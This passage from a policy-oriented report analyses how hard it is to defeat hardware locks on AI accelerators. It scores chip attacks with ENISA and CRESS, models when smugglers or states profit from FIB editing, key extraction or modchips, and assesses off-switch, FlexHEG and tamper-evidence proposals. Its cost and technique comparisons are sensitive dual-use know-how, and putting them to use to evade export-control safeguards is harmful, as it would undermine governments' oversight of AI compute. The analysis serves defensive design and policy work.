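Evaluators score each attack in two parts. Identification covers developing the attack and showing that it succeeds, and exploitation covers repeating it on another copy of the chip. ENISA assumes that a different attacker repeats the attack, using a script with everything the first one learned, such as where to aim a laser and when to fire it. This is a deliberate worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share their results.

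The first number in each pair below is for identification and the second is for exploitation.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public information 0/0; restricted information 2/2; sensitive information 4/3; critical information 6/5; "critical+" information 9/not practical |
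| Samples | Under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

A proficient attacker can follow existing procedures and manuals, while an expert can adapt an attack or invent one. ENISA also counts a FIB operator as an expert, even for a simple, well-known attack, because the machine is so hard to use.

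The knowledge levels depend on how well the developer guards the information. Restricted information goes to other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, and only a few people know "critical+" information. If an attack needs information that exists only on the developer's most secure computers, ENISA calls the attack "not practical" and automatically gives it the highest rating.

Open samples are copies of a chip that let an evaluator run test programs or bypass some protections. The same row covers samples whose secret keys the evaluator knows. Both kinds of sample speed up the evaluation, but a real attacker would have to obtain them. The evaluator therefore scores the attack with and without them, and normally uses the lower total.

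Equipment points depend mainly on the purchase price, whether new or refurbished.

| Purchase price | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €10,000 | Standard | Ordinary computer, simple microscope, voltage-glitching equipment |
| €10,000–200,000 | Specialised | Probing station, laser bench, acid bench, low-end SEM or FIB |
| Over €200,000 | Bespoke | High-end SEM or FIB, chip reverse-engineering workstation |

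The evaluator adds the points for both parts and looks up the total.

| Total | The chip resists attackers whose potential is |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

The easiest successful attack decides the chip's rating. If that attack scores 27, the chip resists attackers rated moderate but not those rated high. Buyers see the result as a certification level. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), the listing for a draft European standard on tamper-resistant chips, matches the moderate rating to AVA_VAN.4 and the high rating to AVA_VAN.5, the top level.

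### Scoring the antifuse attack

IOActive's reading of the RP2350's antifuses is a good example because the team published most of the figures needed for a score. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the attack, then one to two days to extract a key from each target chip. The score below is illustrative and unofficial.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
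|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month | 3 | Under a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Expert | 4 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Under 10 | 0 | Under 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke | 5 | Bespoke | 6 |
| Open samples | Not needed | 0 | – | – |
| **Total** | | **13** | | **14** |

The sum is 27, which is moderate. The attacker needs no open samples because anyone can buy a blank RP2350 and write known patterns into it.

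The equipment score is debatable, however. A new FIB is expensive enough to count as bespoke, but Zonenberg and colleagues used an old model, the FEI Strata 235, which might well cost less than €200,000 used. ENISA also lets evaluators reconsider the bespoke category for equipment that attackers can rent. If the FIB counts as specialised, the attack loses two points in each part, and the total falls to 23, which is only enhanced-basic.

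The chip no longer qualifies for AVA_VAN.4, although the same person does the same work on the same machine as before. ENISA expects to revise its equipment lists as tools become cheaper and easier to get, so a chip's rating can fall even if nobody discovers a new attack.

Two of ENISA's rules favour the higher score. If separate steps of an attack need clearly different kinds of specialised equipment, the evaluator should rate the equipment bespoke. The antifuse attack uses acid to open the package, a polisher to remove the wiring and a FIB to read the memory, so 27 is probably the better score even with a cheap FIB. ENISA also says that an attack with bespoke equipment should be rated at least moderate. The €200,000 boundary therefore matters even more, because an attack just below it has no such minimum.

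Other judgements can change the rating as much.

| Assumption | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke FIB, one key per chip | 27 | Moderate |
| Specialised FIB | 23 | Enhanced-basic |
| Bespoke FIB, experts in several fields needed for both parts | 31 | High |
| Bespoke FIB, one key shared by all chips | 13 | No rating |

The third row would be hard to justify. Developing the attack takes both reverse engineering and skilled handling of the chip, which ENISA lists as separate fields, but someone who has the script doesn't have to repeat the reverse engineering. Counting several experts for identification only gives a total of 29.

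The last row follows from ENISA's rule that exploitation earns no points once an attacker has a master key common to all the chips, since the script can include the key. A score of 13 contradicts the guidance that bespoke equipment should lead to at least a moderate rating. The low score seems more sensible here, because only the first attacker needs a FIB.

So the rating of one well-documented attack can range from none to high, depending on a few decisions by the evaluator. Someone comparing safeguards for accelerators should ask what points are behind a rating, and especially whether the attacker has to use expensive equipment on every chip.

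### Why the scale says little about states

The top rating covers a very wide range of scores. The largest numbers in each row add up to 76 points, or 82 with the extra points for a difficult package. An attack that scores 31 may be within reach of a good private laboratory, while one that scores 60 might take a national programme, but both give the chip the same rating. FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, says the general Common Criteria method has a category called "Beyond High", but that category doesn't separate states from other attackers either.

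An attack earns no extra points for time beyond four months. A state laboratory that works on an accelerator for two years therefore scores the same for time as a company that takes five months. Evaluators may use the four-month step only as an exception, if measurements show how the time would grow. ENISA notes that evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a chip themselves.

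An attack can also take too long to be useful, which ENISA treats as "not practical". It suggests three to five years as a cautious general limit, but prefers to decide case by case. For example, if an issuer cancels a lost card's key within days, an attack that takes a week is too slow. The same reasoning could apply to an accelerator's location key, but only if someone reports the accelerator missing.

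The score for the number of samples has a similar problem. For a chip made in the millions, ENISA's formula puts the "not practical" limit for identification at 2,000 samples. An attack that ruins 101 Rubin accelerators gets the same three points as one that ruins 1,999, although at $55,000 each the chips would cost $5.6 million in the first case and $110 million in the second. Few criminals could pay $5.6 million, and probably only a state or a very large company would consider paying $110 million.

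The knowledge scores assume that the developer's security works. That is reasonable for most attackers, but a state may be able to steal the design. An attack that ENISA rates as not practical might then become one of the easier ones.

The score also leaves out what the attacker stands to gain. GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, uses this scoring method, and O'Donoghue (2026) notes in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that risk analysis is "not really a factor" in it. A key that unlocks one cheap device and a key that hides a smuggled accelerator get the same score if they are equally hard to extract, but a state might spend a thousand times more to extract the second.

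O'Donoghue complains more broadly that people use the method for products it was never meant for, because there are few established alternatives. The method suits smartcards that share a secret key. Larger chips usually each have their own key, so the danger is an attack that scales easily to many devices. The exploitation score covers only one further device, so it would still be 14 at a day and a half per chip, even though extracting keys from 1,000 chips would take one team 1,500 days.

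The method also works poorly for attacks with several parts. O'Donoghue describes a software attack on the secure part of a Qualcomm phone processor that combined four vulnerabilities, each worth six to eight points for identification. Evaluators score the attack as a whole and normally use only the highest level of expertise and equipment, so they don't add the four scores together. If one expert with standard equipment spent more than four months on the whole attack, identification would score only 12 points. An attack on an accelerator could well have several parts too. An attacker might use a laser to copy the start-up code, find a flaw in it, and then build a cheap modchip that exploits the flaw.

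### CRESS

CRESS, the scoring system by Hepp and colleagues for attacks that rely on reverse engineering, includes the attacker's goal and explicitly mentions states. Its scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more severe attacks. Attack potential works the other way round, with more points for harder attacks.

The score combines exploitability and impact. Exploitability depends on who the attacker is, how much of the circuit they must recover, how much of the design is public, how complex the rest of the attack is, and whether they must interfere with the supply chain. Impact depends on whether the attack lets someone steal or change the design, and whether it compromises the device's secrets, correct operation or availability. Each rating is dated because attacks and defences change.

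Attack complexity has five levels, each with a value that feeds into exploitability.

| Complexity | Who could carry out the attack | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | The recovered design is already the prize | 1.00 |
| Low | A hobbyist | 0.93 |
| Medium | An unspecialised laboratory | 0.76 |
| High | A specialised laboratory | 0.50 |
| Extreme | Someone with unlimited resources, such as a state | 0.28 |

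Most of the values and weights come from 21 interviews with experts, five of whom were the researchers themselves. Misunderstandings made two interviews unusable, which left 19 for most questions. The experts disagreed sharply about how dangerous an ordinary customer is as an attacker. Most thought very dangerous, because malicious customers are common, but some pointed out that a customer can affect only a few devices. However, a customer who smuggles 1,000 accelerators can affect many devices.

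The final score is

10 × (0.65 × *E* × *R* + 0.84 × *I*) ÷ 1.49,

where *E* is exploitability and *I* is impact, both adjusted to run from about 0 to 1. *R* is 1 if no countermeasure exists and 0.63 if one does. Impact can therefore contribute up to 5.6 points. Exploitability can contribute up to 4.4, or 2.8 if there is a countermeasure.

Hepp and colleagues score six cases. In one, a customer reads cryptographic keys from unprotected memory with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). The design is secret, but the customer needs only raw images of the memory and an unspecialised laboratory. The keys give full control of the device. The attack scores 7.36, the highest of the six, and nearly five of those points come from its impact. The laser attack on AES that Courbon and colleagues sped up with SEM images scores 4.42.

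The memory case also shows why a rating's date matters. Hepp and colleagues dated theirs December 2023 and listed antifuses as a possible countermeasure, but IOActive's team read the RP2350's antifuses in 2024.

CRESS doesn't measure state capability well, even with its top level of complexity. That level specifies no budget or abilities, and "unlimited resources" doesn't describe the modest team and budget that a typical target seems to have received in the leaked US documents. The level also has little effect on the total score, which falls only from about 6 to 5 in an example from Hepp and colleagues when complexity changes from low to extreme.

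That reduction makes sense for a bank card, whose issuer has little to fear from an attack that only a state can carry out, but much less for export controls on accelerators, where a state laboratory may be the most likely attacker.

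## Estimating the gap between attackers for an AI accelerator

Whether a smuggler with 1,000 accelerators would attack them depends mostly on money, and a designer can't work it out using attack potential or CRESS. A simple calculation shows how money affects the decision. Its inputs are all illustrative, because nobody has published what it costs to defeat a safeguard on an accelerator.

### When an attack pays

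Call the cost of developing an attack *F*, the cost of repeating it on each further chip *m*, and the attacker's gain from each chip *v*. For *N* chips, the attacker spends *F* + *Nm* and gains *Nv*, so the attack pays if

*N* > *F* ÷ (*v* − *m*).

With *F* = $20 million, *m* = $2,000 and *v* = $10,000, the attacker needs more than 2,500 chips to profit. If *m* is at least as large as *v*, the attack loses money however many chips the attacker has.

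Twenty million dollars would roughly cover 100 ruined Rubin accelerators, ten focused ion beam (FIB) instruments at $500,000 each, and 30 specialists for two years at the $136,000 per position in the leaked NSA budget. If the project has only a 50% chance of working, the attacker needs twice as many chips to break even on average as it would if success were certain.

Black-market prices give some idea of *v*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists one case in which about 4,800 smuggled chips, worth roughly $180 million at the server maker's price, sold for $230 million, a mark-up of about $10,400 per chip. In another case, 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million, a mark-up of $26,500 per chip. Smugglers have to pay for shipping and front companies out of the mark-up, so $10,000 is a reasonable guess at what they could spend on an attack.

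The cost per chip, *m*, depends heavily on who owns the machine. In January 2025, the University of Washington charged $365 an hour for FIB time with an operator. If each accelerator needs 24 hours, *m* is $8,760 at that price and the attacker needs about 16,000 chips. At the university's newer price of $461 an hour, *m* is $11,064 and the attack is never profitable.

A state that owns its FIBs pays much less per chip than a smuggler who rents them. Over five years, owning one costs about $150,000 a year, and five operators could run it around the clock for another $680,000 a year. At one accelerator a day, that is about $2,300 per chip, and the attacker breaks even at about 2,600 chips. The attack can therefore be worthwhile for the state even when the smuggler would lose money on it.

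### Which input matters most

Starting from the first example, the table shows how many chips the attacker needs if one input halves or doubles.

| Input | Halved | Unchanged | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost, *F* | 1,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Cost per further chip, *m* | 2,222 | 2,500 | 3,333 |
| Gain per chip, *v* | 6,667 | 2,500 | 1,111 |

The margin between *v* and *m* matters most, since it determines whether the attack can pay at all. Here *m* looks like the least important input only because it is small compared with *v*. When *m* is $8,760, raising it by another 10% increases the number of chips from about 16,000 to 55,000.

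Ruined chips can use up that margin quickly. If the attacker ruins one accelerator in ten, each success costs an extra $6,100 in hardware at Rubin prices. When *m* is otherwise $2,000, that raises the number of chips needed from 2,500 to about 10,600. At a loss rate above about one in eight, the attack never pays for itself.

A designer who wants to stop smugglers should therefore try to raise the cost of attacking each chip. Doubling the cost of the first attack only doubles the number of chips needed to recoup it, and a large smuggling network might already have that many.

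None of this works as well against a state, because a state may not care about resale prices. If it values each unlocked accelerator at $50,000, perhaps because it can't get the computing power any other way, even renting machines at $11,064 per chip would pay off after about 500 chips. Development time can still reduce the gain. If the accelerators stay useful for four years and the attack takes two years to develop, the state loses roughly half the benefit from chips already in stock.

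### How many instruments the work needs

The number of machines is

chips per year × hours per chip ÷ (8,760 × the share of time each machine works).

Editing 10,000 accelerators a year at 24 hours each takes 240,000 machine hours, so the attacker needs at least 28 FIBs running continuously, or 40 running 70% of the time. At seven hours per accelerator, the time Tarnovsky reportedly needed for later smartcard-type chips, eight FIBs running continuously would be enough.

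Twenty-eight FIBs would cost about $14 million, which is small compared with the $550 million value of 10,000 Rubin accelerators. Finding people to run the FIBs would be harder. At five operators per machine, the work needs 140 trained people, about two-thirds of the civilian staff of the NSA's Analysis of Target Systems project in 2012.

A state could probably manage this. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a state secretly breaking an AI treaty could involve hundreds of specialists, and that one doing so openly could use thousands. A company breaking domestic rules would have to rely on a few trusted employees, because other employees might report it. A criminal group has the same problem, and renting 28 FIBs around the clock would attract attention.

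### What the attacker must repeat

The next table holds *F* at $20 million and *v* at $10,000 and varies what the attacker has to do to each chip. The costs of the modchip and of reading a key from a working chip are guesses.

| Work on each further chip | *m* | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None, because all the chips share a secret | About $0 | 2,000 |
| Fitting a modchip that repeats a fault | $1,000 | 2,200 |
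| Reading the chip's own key and leaving it working | $5,000 | 4,000 |
| Seven hours of rented FIB editing, with one chip in ten ruined | $9,300 | 30,000 |
| Reading the chip's own key by destroying it | Over $55,000 | Never |

The first row is too favorable to the defender, because extracting a shared key might cost far less than $20 million. If it took ten ruined accelerators and $100,000 of laboratory work, the attacker would break even at 65 chips.

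Per-device keys remove that option, but they help much less if optical probing can read a key from a working accelerator, which nobody has publicly shown. The estimate in the modchip row depends on luck, since the attacker first has to find a fault that works reliably on every chip.

### A hobbyist, a criminal group and a state laboratory

The ranges below are for an attack on one current accelerator design.

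| | Hobbyist | Criminal group | State laboratory | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $500–25,000 | $250,000–20 million | $1 million–100 million, perhaps more | Known cases at the low end for hobbyists and criminals; otherwise guesses |
| Time | 2–12 months, part-time | 6–18 months | 1–4 years | Attacks on simpler chips; the state range is a guess |
| Instruments | Home-built laser, a few hours on a rented FIB | 1–3 rented or used FIBs, or a hired laboratory | 5–40 FIBs, fast electron microscopes, laser stations | Published prices; the state numbers are guesses |
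| Accelerators it can afford to ruin | 0–1 | 5–100 | 100–1,000 | Calculated from prices |
| Inside knowledge | Public documents | Perhaps a bribed employee | Perhaps stolen designs or keys | Thefts from other industries |
| Likely reach | Repeating published attacks, rough faults | Extracting a shared key, fitting modchips, editing perhaps hundreds of chips | Also reading keys from working chips and editing thousands a year | Inferred from older chips and chipmakers' work |
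| Confidence in that reach | Moderate | Low | Moderate for a few chips, low for thousands | Judgement |

The hobbyist column has the best evidence because hobbyists publish their work. The low end of the criminal budget is close to the $278,500 that Jung Kwak paid and offered for help with a television smartcard. The high end, $20 million, is a guess based on the size of the smuggling business. Epoch AI describes an alleged scheme that diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, and $20 million is less than 1% of that.

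The public evidence on states shows motive, some equipment and modest budgets for ordinary targets, but no successful attack on an accelerator. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that most, if not all, published physical attacks on language-model systems concern software running on ordinary chips. It considers future attacks on systems built from several dies equally realistic, but that is a prediction.

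The gap between a criminal group and a state therefore depends on the safeguard. Either might extract a shared key, since that takes only one good laboratory and some spare chips. The state has a much larger advantage when a safeguard forces attackers to work carefully on every accelerator, because it can own the machines, train the operators and absorb the losses. Stolen design files would widen the gap further.

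### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie proposes scattering thousands of licence-checking blocks across the die to make the attacker's cost per chip enormous. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so an old licence won't work. A valid licence adds to the block's usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls as the chip computes.

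The attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the essential logic they control.

Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, the attacker must edit half of them, and each edit takes ten minutes, which is a guess. Each accelerator would then need 833 hours of FIB time, or five weeks nonstop. At $461 an hour, the edits would cost about $384,000, seven times the price of a Rubin accelerator, even if every edit succeeds. Editing 10,000 accelerators a year would take about 950 FIBs.

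Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret, non-state project with $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. The "ambitious" version is to resist a state. A budget of $1 billion for 10,000 chips is $100,000 per chip, so the design meets the main aim only if unlocking each chip costs at least that much. By the estimate above it would, as long as the attacker has to edit the blocks one at a time.

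An attacker would look for a way to avoid that, such as a flaw that the blocks share. Whoever stole the issuer's private key could license any chip, so Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence. An attacker might also rewrite a program to use only parts of the chip that no block controls. The designer would have to check the whole layout to rule this out.

Nobody has published a working prototype of these off-switches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, places them among those that still need research and development. Adding thousands of blocks would also complicate the layout of an already difficult chip, and a mistake in the blocks could disable honest customers' accelerators.

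### FlexHEG and the size of the box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) use a single "guarantee processor" instead of thousands of tiny locks. This processor monitors the accelerator and checks that its use follows agreed rules. Both chips sit inside an enclosure that detects break-ins and can permanently disable the accelerator. Ansari points out that one processor in one enclosure is easier to protect than blocks spread across a die, but creates a single point of failure.

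*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that these devices would have to resist tampering even by states. In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states "can likely compromise" them, but couldn't estimate the cost per device.

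That cost depends partly on how many accelerators share an enclosure. Suppose opening an enclosure costs $50,000. If it holds a single accelerator, the attack never breaks even at *v* = $10,000. With eight accelerators inside, the cost falls to $6,250 per chip and the attacker breaks even at about 5,300 chips. With a full rack of 72, the cost is under $700 per chip, and 2,150 chips are enough to break even.

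Small enclosures are therefore much safer, but they take longer to develop because each must fit a particular accelerator and its cooling. Large ones are hard to maintain. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 accelerators that stopped 466 times in 54 days, with confirmed hardware faults causing 78% of the unexpected stops. An operator who can't open the enclosure for repairs would need spare accelerators inside it.

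FlexHEG may also arrive too late for the chips that matter. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready by 2027, but estimated that a version built into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to design and to displace older hardware. A forum post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 but that none was active when it was published. It estimates, counting from early 2026, that fully tamper-proof hardware could be widely deployed around 2032–2037, given generous funding and help from chipmakers.

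### Preventing, detecting and slowing an attack

A safeguard can be useful even if a state can break it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with firmware, then making chips show signs of tampering, and working towards tamper-proof hardware only later. Ansari also argues for tamper evidence over an absolute barrier, by analogy with nuclear inspections.

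Tamper evidence is effective against large operations. If a holder has altered a share *f* of its accelerators and an inspector picks *s* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators and its owner has altered 1,000. An inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, if the signs of tampering are visible. If the owner has altered only ten, the chance is 3%. Inspections would therefore do little to protect a secret that an attacker can steal from one chip and use everywhere. Petrie and Aarne add that a company could report a few opened accelerators as lost.

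The inspector also has to see the right hardware. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee quotes a 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China and put them on other servers before an inspection. A tamper-evident seal doesn't help if the sealed accelerator is in another country, unless the inspector can check the accelerator's identity cryptographically.

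Ping-based location checks can reveal a missing accelerator without a site visit. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. CSET compared five kinds of location check, and only physical inspections and ping-based checks met its standards for security and accuracy. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET still recommends inspections for following up on suspicious results.

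Slowing an attack can limit how many accelerators a state unlocks. If each accelerator needs a day under a FIB, a state with 28 machines can unlock about 10,000 a year. It can buy more machines, but training operators takes time. That delay may be enough for a government that wants to keep a rival's stock of computing power small for a few years. It is much less useful for protecting a secret that can be extracted from a single accelerator.

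### The sceptics' case

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, considers control of computing power a particularly important way to govern AI. But in a 2024 paper that Ansari quotes, Sastry, Heim and colleagues called hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative" and "unproven". Heim and others also judged that a cloud provider couldn't yet verify the details of a customer's AI work without looking at the customer's code or data. So even a lock that withstood every physical attack might not show whether the chip's owner was obeying the rules.

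Physical attack is just as serious a problem. CNAS, which supports these mechanisms, acknowledges that commercial versions are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who holds the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against such attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. Petrie and Aarne between them helped write the off-switch, FlexHEG and CNAS proposals, so the proposals' agreement is not independent evidence that the designs would work.

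Other sceptics doubt that controlling chips is enough, even if the locks hold. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", citing better algorithms and a growing grey market. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* says that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale. It adds that an accelerator's location wouldn't reveal whether a chip in Singapore was training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

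The claim about scale now looks too strong, since Nvidia's own tool covers more than 100,000 chips. The objection about customers still stands, because a location check can show where an accelerator is but not who is using it.

Supporters mostly reply that a lock doesn't have to be perfect. Petrie and Aarne would accept a system that makes cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. This is a good answer about smugglers, who need to make a profit, but a weaker one about a state willing to lose money to get a few thousand accelerators.

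Heim's doubts about enforcement have also held up reasonably well. Two years later, Ansari judged that the main enforcement designs still needed research, but that software-based location checks were close to ready. The mechanisms closest to deployment depend most on keys and firmware, which an attacker who has the chip can try to access.

### Other ways for a state to get computing power

Smuggling has been an easier option for China than breaking locks. CSET cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into the country in 2024 and 2025. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips have the combined computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

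Much of that total is extrapolated, because public allegations cover only about 157,000 chips, some of which may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade but allows for 10% to 80%. For 2024, it estimates 169,000 chips, compared with a median of about 140,000 from CNAS (2025). Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, about 105,000 chips a year, is ten times what 28 FIBs could edit.

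A laboratory attack can't replace smuggling, because the attacker needs chips to attack. If smuggled chips have a lock that stops them from working abroad, the attack adds a cost to each one. At $8,760 of FIB time per chip, that cost would equal a third of the larger mark-up in Epoch AI's examples and 84% of the smaller one. Many smugglers would probably switch to older chips without locks.

To maintain the present flow, a state would have to edit 225,000 accelerators a year. At 24 hours each, this would take at least 617 FIBs and about 3,100 operators. The machines would cost around $310 million, only 2.5% of the cost of the accelerators at Rubin prices. But a state could hardly hide a project of that size, and it would have to train thousands of people for work that few can do now.

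It could also avoid the locks. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent accelerators in foreign data centres, subject to checks on the customer and the use. China also makes its own accelerators, and the United States has allowed some sales of American ones to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concluded in February that legal sales of Nvidia's H200 help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power in the short term, and found no sign that the sales were slowing China's effort to replace American technology.

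These alternatives reduce *v*, because an unlocked accelerator is worth only what it adds to the computing power the state could get elsewhere. If legal chips and foreign data centres cut *v* from $10,000 to $5,000, an attack with *F* at $20 million and *m* at $2,000 would have to unlock about 6,700 chips to break even, instead of 2,500. If the United States closed those routes and the locks were the only remaining obstacle, the gain from breaking them would rise.
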